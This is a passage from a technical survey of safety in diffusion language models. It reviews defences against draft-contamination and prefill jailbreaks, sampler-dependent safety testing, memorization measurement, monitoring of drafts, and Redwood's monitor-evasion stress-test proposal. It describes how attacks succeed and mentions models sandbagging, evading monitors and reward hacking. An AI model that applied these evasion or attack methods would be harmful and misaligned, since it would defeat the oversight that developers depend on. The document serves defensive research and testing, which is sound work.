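Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) point out in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* that ordinary safety training always starts from a fully masked response. The model therefore learns to produce safe text from that state, but not from a draft that already contains part of a harmful answer.

Their method, recovery alignment, starts training runs from such drafts. The model denoises each one to the end, and an existing reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness. GRPO then updates the model. Too much harmful text at the beginning would make training unstable, so the starting step t rises gradually:

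t = t_min + (s/S) · (t_max − t_min)

where s is the current training update and S is the total, 2,500 in this case. A later starting step means that more of the harmful answer is already filled in.

The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA-8B on 100 harmful requests. The "clean start" column shows results for the same reward training, except that it always begins with a fully masked response.

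| | Original | MOSA | Clean start | Recovery alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful text in one-eighth of the draft | 89 | 80 | 77 | 8 |
| Harmful text in one-quarter of the draft | 97 | 95 | 92 | 51 |
| An attack made for masked diffusion models | 92 | 87 | 82 | 36 |
| Average of three attacks made for autoregressive models | 73 | 57 | 58 | 42 |

The clean-start column shows that most of the gain comes from the contaminated drafts rather than the reward. Training on these drafts also helps against attacks that never touch the draft. This may be because any harmful response has to pass through partly harmful drafts, which gives the model more chances to change course. However, one of the three autoregressive attacks still succeeded 72 percent of the time, down from 93 percent before training.

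MOSA does much worse here than in its developers' own tests, which used different attacks, requests and judges. MOSA was also designed for attackers who can change only the prompt, but even on the three attacks of that kind, it does no better than clean-start training.

When a quarter of the draft is harmful, recovery alignment fails about half the time. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest this is because a coherent safe response is almost impossible to write around that much fixed text. A2D avoids this problem because the model can stop without making the whole response coherent. Only recovery alignment, however, teaches the model to continue and write something useful. No one has compared the two methods directly.

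LLaDA-8B's average score over 11 ability benchmarks rose slightly, from 52.2 to 52.6 percent, although some individual scores fell. Its HumanEval score fell from 22.0 to 17.1 percent, or from 36 solved problems to 28, and its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell by about 3 points. A gain of nearly 6 points on a test of truthfulness offset much of these losses. None of the 11 benchmarks measures needless refusals.

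### Keeping refusals that appear early

The remaining defences change only the sampler. The simplest follows from the finding that refusals often appear during denoising and then fade. Wang and colleagues propose refusal-aware early commitment (RAEC), which adds up the probabilities of the refusal words at each early position and compares them with the total for ten words of compliance, such as "sure" and "certainly". It fills in the likeliest refusal word if, for three steps in a row,

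- the refusal total exceeds a small threshold, about 0.006 for LLaDA and 0.002 for Dream;
- it exceeds the compliance total by a set margin;
- at least one refusal word is among the top candidates.

The gains are modest for LLaDA and larger for Dream. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, LLaDA's unsafe responses fell from 29 to 23 percent without an attack and from 41 to 34 percent under an attack made for masked diffusion models. Dream's fell from 10 to 5 percent without the attack and from 27 to 13 percent with it. Accuracy in mathematics and news classification changed by at most half a point. These tasks are unlikely to set off a refusal, so harmless questions on sensitive subjects would have been a harder test.

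### DiffuGuard

DiffuGuard, from Li and colleagues, combines two changes. The first is a compromise between confident and random remasking. Each prediction gets the score

(1 − α) · confidence + α · random number between 0 and 1

and the sampler keeps those with the highest scores. Suppose "Here" has a confidence of 0.6, "Sorry" has 0.5, and the sampler keeps only one. With α = 0.3, it keeps "Sorry" 29 percent of the time instead of never. The value of α falls to zero over the run, so the randomness affects mainly the early steps, which matter most for safety, and does less damage to the quality of the text.

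The second change is an audit of the first block of text. Before generation, the model processes the harmful request alone, and the developer averages its activations. The developer does the same for the full input at the first denoising step and computes

divergence = 1 − cosine similarity of the two averages

A high divergence suggests that something in the input has changed the model's normal reaction to the request. The sampler then remasks a random part of the block and regenerates it, with the previous tokens forbidden at those positions. This works only if the developer can tell the request apart from whatever an attacker has added.

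The table gives average success rates over six sets of jailbreaks. The safety reminder is a short instruction added to the prompt.

| | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B | MMaDA-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.1 | 46.7 | 34.9 | 62.7 | 47.9 |
| Safety reminder only | 30.4 | 28.2 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 33.1 |
| DiffuGuard only | 31.1 | 32.0 | 7.6 | 40.4 | 27.8 |
| Both | 17.5 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 18.3 | 14.7 |

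The paper's main figure of 14.7 percent includes the reminder, which adds almost no overhead. On three of the four models, the reminder alone did slightly better than DiffuGuard alone. DiffuGuard's clearest advantage is on Dream, where the audit stopped most attacks designed for diffusion models. LLaDA's mathematics accuracy fell from 74.7 to 71.7 percent with both the audit and the random remasking but barely changed with the audit alone, so the drop comes from the random remasking.

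A later test of DiffuGuard was less favourable. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran it on Dream against an attack made for masked diffusion models. The attack's success rate fell from 82 to 33 percent according to HarmBench's classifier, but the share of responses that Llama Guard rated unsafe rose from 81 to 84 percent. Perplexity rose from 11 to 537, which means that much of the text was close to gibberish, and HarmBench's classifier may have counted many responses as safe because they were useless. When the repair could change only positions that had started out masked, perplexity rose to 47, but the success rate according to HarmBench's classifier fell only to 69 percent.

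### Steering away from unsafe examples

Yusuf and colleagues propose a defence of their own, SADDER, which works like the guidance described earlier but pushes away from a condition. It uses a reference set of unsafe texts, typically 500 to 1,000. At each step it estimates what the finished text would be if it came from this set, and moves the model's prediction x̂ in the other direction:

x̂ + w · (x̂ − x̂_unsafe)

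The weight w grows as the draft comes to resemble the unsafe texts. When w is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.3 under the model and 0.8 under the unsafe estimate gets a new probability of 0.2. SADDER applies this correction only at positions where the network's activation is closer to the average for harmful responses than to the average for safe ones. An earlier version, SAD, applied it at every position.

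On prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, SADDER lowered the unsafe rate of LLaDA's base model from 39 to 29 percent, compared with 32 percent for SAD. SADDER also did less harm to ordinary text, whose perplexity rose from 17.5 to 18.4 under SADDER and to 30.0 under SAD. Best-of-eight lowered the unsafe rate further, to 19 percent, but took eight times as many network runs.

SADDER is less useful against jailbreaks. Its stronger variant, which begins with SAD's correction at every position, lowered the success rate of one diffusion-specific attack on Dream from 52 to 43 percent, and of another only from 82 to 79 percent. The variant also reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 56 to 18 percent, but harmful responses to similar prompts that were unsafe rose from 0 to about 7 percent.

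### Comparing the defences

The tests of all six methods include the same attack, which was designed for masked diffusion models. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after each defence.

| | What it changes | Models tested | Attack success, LLaDA-8B | Measured cost in ability, LLaDA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSA | Weights | LLaDA-8B | 92 → 87, in Yamabe and Sakuma's test | Mathematics −1.5 points, programming −2.4 |
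| A2D | Weights | LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5, Dream-7B | 83 → 1 | Within 2 points of other fine-tuned versions |
| Recovery alignment | Weights | LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5, MMaDA-8B | 92 → 36 | Average +0.4, programming −4.9 |
| RAEC | Sampler | LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B | 41 → 34 | Mathematics −0.2 |
| DiffuGuard | Sampler | LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5, Dream-7B, MMaDA-8B | 99 → 52 | Mathematics −3.0 |
| SADDER | Sampler | LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B, Duo, UDLM | 82 → 78, on Dream-7B | Slightly higher perplexity on harmless text |

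The rates for LLaDA without a defence range from 41 to 99 percent, even though the attack and the model are the same. The papers use different requests, judges and settings, so small differences between the defences mean little. A2D's lead is probably too large to be explained by these differences in setup, and it is consistent with A2D's method of training directly on the situation the attack creates. Recovery alignment also trains on contaminated drafts and comes second among the methods that change the weights. The situations used in training therefore seem to matter more than which part of the response the developer protects.

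Sampling-time defences are easier to add and remove than safety training, and a company can use both. They offer little protection for open-weight models, because users choose their own sampler.

All these results come from small or early models. LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA date from 2025 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while LLaDA 2.1 has a 100-billion-parameter version. No published test of these defences appears to cover LLaDA 2.1, Mercury or DiffusionGemma. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to newer designs.

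The type of noise is one reason they might not. Only SADDER's tests include Duo and UDLM, two research models that use random-token noise, as DiffusionGemma does. On UDLM, SADDER lowered the unsafe rate from 69 to 46 percent, slightly better than SAD, but on Duo, SAD reached lower rates at every strength. Neither test involved a jailbreak.

With this kind of noise, both a harmful phrase and an early refusal can still change after they appear in the draft, so RAEC would have to keep restoring its refusal word. A2D would need a new version of its loss, since there are no masks to mark where the end-of-text token belongs. But a model trained to predict that token throughout a harmful canvas might erase the harmful text instead of only stopping after it.

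Response lengths also differ. Yamabe and Sakuma used 128 tokens by default, which is half of a DiffusionGemma canvas, and Jeung and colleagues used 512, which is two canvases. In a longer response, harmful text in a finished canvas stays in the context, as it would in an autoregressive model. Refusal training that worked only in the first canvas would then be shallow in the original sense, except that it would cover the first 256 tokens instead of the first few.

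## Testing a diffusion model for safety

A safety test of a diffusion model measures its weights and its sampler together. DiffuGuard and similar defences make the same weights safer by changing only how the sampler fills in tokens. Users also change sampler settings to gain speed, which can unintentionally alter the model's behaviour.

The clearest evidence comes from a test of social bias. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, gave LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B 10,000 questions about pairs of people, where one answer fits a stereotype. Half of the questions don't contain enough information to choose, so the right answer is neither person. For these, the score is

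bias = (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all answers

They tried 24 combinations of block length, number of tokens filled in per step, and rule for choosing which positions to fill. Every model's bias scores varied by more than 40 percent between settings, and the ranking of the three models by bias also changed. Chance doesn't explain this, because the scores changed even when LLaDA's sampler made no random choices. But at fast settings, the models often failed to answer in the required format. The scores exclude those cases, which makes the results less reliable, especially for Dream.

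Fine-tuning against bias lowered the average bias score, but scores still depended on settings. After one kind of training, LLaDA could still rank first, second or third among the three models. Autoregressive models' bias scores also vary with settings such as temperature, but diffusion adds more settings to check.

### Settings that change behaviour

Response length can affect safety even without an attack. With LLaDA, the user has to choose the length before generation starts. In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three LLaDA models and Dream on plain harmful requests. The share of harmful responses rose from about 1 percent at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14 percent at 1,024. Changing the block length between 16 and 128 tokens made little difference. But *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports that TraDo, a model converted from an autoregressive one, produces garbled or empty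 text when its blocks are longer than the recommended 4 tokens.

The sampler's rule for choosing which positions to fill first affected privacy. Mo and colleagues had the models act as database managers holding personal information. On average, the models leaked it in 54 percent of cases when the sampler filled positions at random, and in 42 percent when it started with those where the model was most confident. Filling from right to left lowered the rate to 23 percent, but mainly because the text was poor. Since a broken sampler can also lower the rate of harmful output, a safety test should measure text quality too.

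Step count and temperature can be hard to separate. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026), an unchanged model's perplexity fell from 107 with 1,024 ordinary steps to 41 with 64 steps and sharpened probabilities. In DiffusionGemma, the step limit sets the temperature schedule. Reducing the limit from the usual 48 to 24 lowers the temperature at step 12 from 0.71 to 0.62, which changes the output even if the model would have stopped at step 12 anyway. The entropy budget and the stopping rule also affect the output.

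Comparisons also need the same number of samples per prompt. Suppose an attack always works on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the rest. Its success rate is 10 percent, however many times the tester tries each prompt. If the attack works on every prompt a tenth of the time, one try per prompt still gives 10 percent, but ten tries give about 65 percent if a single success counts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that this kind of counting, not the decoding settings, explained the higher attack success rates in an earlier study of language models.

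No published study appears to have measured how DiffusionGemma's refusals change with its sampler. This matters in practice because outside researchers already build new generation methods on the model. For example, the method in *One Block Ahead* (2026) interacts with the model's sampler, stopping rule and self-conditioning.

### Two modes, one set of weights

DiffusionGemma's weights can also generate text autoregressively, and its developers suggest choosing the mode for each request based on the request's difficulty and how quickly the user needs an answer. A single product could therefore use both modes, and a safety test of one mode would cover only part of the product.

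Capability scores show that results from one mode carry over poorly to the other. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists nearly equal scores on IFEval, 97.4 percent for denoising and 97.2 for autoregression. But on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, denoising scores 47.6 and autoregression 59.1. With gaps this uneven, the refusal rate in one mode can't be inferred from the rate in the other. Refusals could also differ because only denoising can revise the opening words of a response, which could help a model recover from a bad start or make it abandon a good one.

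Running the same harmful prompts through Gemma 4 and through DiffusionGemma in both its autoregressive and diffusion modes would separate the effects of training from those of the generation method. A difference between Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma's autoregressive mode would come from the conversion and further training, and a difference between DiffusionGemma's two modes would come from how they generate text.

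Testers should also run the model with and without written reasoning. With image prompts, DiffusionGemma sometimes omits the marker that ends its reasoning. This is one reason it scores lower on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, with reasoning (54.3) than without (66.0). A safety test that looks for the answer after that marker could miss a harmful answer.

### Replacing exact probabilities

Some standard tests use the probability that a model assigns to a particular text. Memorization tests, for example, use it to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce private training data. The ELBO is a poor substitute for estimating the probability of one rare output, because it can be far below the true value.

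Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, instead choose random orders for filling in the hidden tokens. For each order, they multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens, then average the products:

p̂ = average over orders of Π p(correct token | tokens already recovered)

In the "red moon" example, after the failed penalty, this average is the true probability of 0.225, whereas the ELBO implied 0.14. The number of attempts n needed to recover the text at least once with probability P is then

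n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p̂)

If p̂ is 0.001, an even chance of recovery takes 693 attempts.

Luo and colleagues checked a single-step version of the estimate against 100,000 actual generations for each of 200 passages, and the two agreed closely. They had selected passages with an estimated probability above 1 in 1,000, so the check is weak evidence about rarer outputs. The average is also wrong for a sampler that chooses positions by confidence, unless the tester uses the orders that sampler produces. DiffusionGemma can change a position repeatedly, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. Testers can generate many outputs and count the failures, but measuring rare failures takes a large number of runs. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000.

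The number of generation steps strongly affects memorization results. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on emails from the energy company Enron, then gave it the text preceding each of 3,000 email addresses. They counted the addresses it had at least an even chance of reproducing within 10,000 attempts. The count was 9 when the model filled in the whole address in one step and 179 when it filled in one token at a time. A privacy test at a fast setting could therefore miss most of what a slower one would reveal.

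In the same test, a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters reproduced 16 addresses at the slow setting, compared with 213 for an autoregressive model trained on the same data. This doesn't prove that the diffusion model memorized less. The test requires models to continue a text from its beginning, as autoregressive models are trained to do, and Luo and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the gap. Their definition lets the tester hide any part of a text, so tests can also supply the words that come after the hidden part.

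### Testing more than the opening

Safety tests for autoregressive models often fix the first words of a response and check whether the model still refuses. A diffusion model could pass such a test because its training protected only the opening. When Wang and colleagues fixed a compliant phrase three-quarters of the way through the response, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 1 to 30 percent for the safety-trained LLaDA-8B, but only from 2 to 5 percent for Dream.

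Testers can instead fix text at several positions, including after the response. Mo and colleagues found that placing text after the response raised LLaDA's rate of harmful responses from 3 to 36 percent, even though the text was a warning about the harm the request could cause. This test applies most directly to open-weight models and to services that let users fill gaps in a text.

Testing with any fixed set of inserted texts will underestimate the worst case. Mo and colleagues tested Mercury Edit 2, which Inception offers only through its own interface. The model gave no harmful responses to plain requests from two test sets. With fixed texts inserted around the response, the rates of harmful responses were 70 and 74 percent, and an automatic search for more effective texts and settings raised them to 94 and 83 percent. Longer texts didn't always have a stronger effect, partly because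 some models began describing the inserted text instead of answering the request.

### Monitoring before the text is finished

A monitor that reads only the finished text misses any content the model overwrote, including refusals. Reading drafts or activations can help, but the result depends on the step. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that activations associated with harmful content in LLaDA were weak early in the first block and strong later. A threshold suited to late steps would probably miss early warnings. In successful jailbreaks, 80 percent of the tokens that exceeded the paper's threshold when the sampler filled them in still exceeded it 32 steps later.

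*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes ReFuse, a classifier that reads activations at the first step, before the sampler has filled in anything. It stayed effective without retraining when the response length and the remasking rule changed. A classifier trained on the first step can learn signals that differ from those in later text. It can judge what kind of response the model is likely to produce, but it can't check what the model then writes, so a developer would still need to monitor the output.

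### Why an image scorer can't certify its own training

For image generators, a scorer used as a training reward can't also show that training worked. Suppose its score is an image's true quality plus an independent error that varies as much as quality does, and training favours images that score 2 points above average. On average, 1 of those points is quality and the other is error. A second scorer with unrelated errors would correctly rate these images 1 point above average. But if the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second scorer's rating would be 1.5 points above average, which still overstates the improvement.

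A held-out scorer can expose reward hacking, as HPSv3 did when training for legible text lowered image quality. But it can't rule out reward hacking, because scorers trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. Human ratings measure more directly what people think of the images, and in Cassano and colleagues' check, people found artifacts far more often than a vision-language model did. People can rate only a small sample, though, so finding rare harmful images still requires automatic classifiers.

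Reports of image tests also need to include the sampler settings, because a difference in guidance explains why Choi and colleagues' experiments and Flow-GRPO start from different GenEval scores.

### What developers have published

Google's model card *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it* describes automated and human safety evaluations covering child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google ran the evaluations without safety filters and reports "minimal policy violations", few unjustified refusals, and major improvements over earlier Gemma models.

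The card gives no figures for any of this. It names the sampler used for the capability benchmarks but not the sampler or mode used for the safety tests. The comparison is with Gemma 3 and 3n, so it doesn't show whether converting Gemma 4 to diffusion made the model more or less safe. The results refer to "all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma has only one, so some of the wording may come from the card for the Gemma 4 family. The technical report's benchmark tables contain no safety tests, and NVIDIA's card for the model lists the testing data as undisclosed.

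The detailed safety figures discussed here for Mercury and LLaDA come from outside researchers. A useful developer report would give violation rates by category, refusal rates on harmless prompts, and the sampler settings used to measure both.

### Redwood's proposal for outside verification

Harmful-output tests don't show how much reasoning a model can hide. In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to do three things:

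- Report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification.
- Share evidence about monitorability regularly, for example every six months, and let outside experts check it and run their own tests.
- Publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, including how they weigh performance against monitorability.

In the proposed stress tests, testers would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measure how often it completes the side task without a monitor catching it. They would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then optimize the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor, because the model might otherwise underperform on purpose.

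The main drawback is that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property. Redwood argues that the public interest justifies this and suggests ways to reveal less. Outside experts could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and companies could report depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's. Competitors could still infer from a sudden rise in reported depth that a company had adopted a new design.

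Depth is also an incomplete measure. Redwood notes that agents could communicate by sharing stored attention vectors, which people can't read, while adding little depth. A report on a diffusion model would have to state the step limit and which states the report counts as readable, since DiffusionGemma's bound depends on both.

The proposal covers general-purpose models, including unreleased prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It excludes specialized image generators. DiffusionGemma is well below that level of capability, so the proposal would affect diffusion models mainly if a company built a much stronger diffusion language model.

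### A short test list

1. Run the same prompts at the recommended settings, a faster setting and a slower one. Saito and colleagues' ranking of models changed with the settings.
2. Test every mode that users can run. DiffusionGemma's two modes are level on some benchmarks and more than 10 points apart on others.
3. Include long responses. Harmful answers to plain requests rose from about 1 to 14 percent in Mo and colleagues' tests.
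4. Fix text at several positions and search for worse cases. On Mercury Edit 2, searching raised one harmful-response rate from 70 to 94 percent.
5. Test memorization one token at a time as well as at normal speed. LLaDA reproduced 179 email addresses that way, compared with 9 in a single step.
6. Count garbled outputs separately from refusals. Right-to-left filling appeared to protect privacy mainly because it produced poor text.
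7. Check image models with people and with scorers that played no part in training. Scores for legible text rose while HPSv3 fell.
8. Repeat the tests after fine-tuning, which can change how many denoising steps DiffusionGemma takes.
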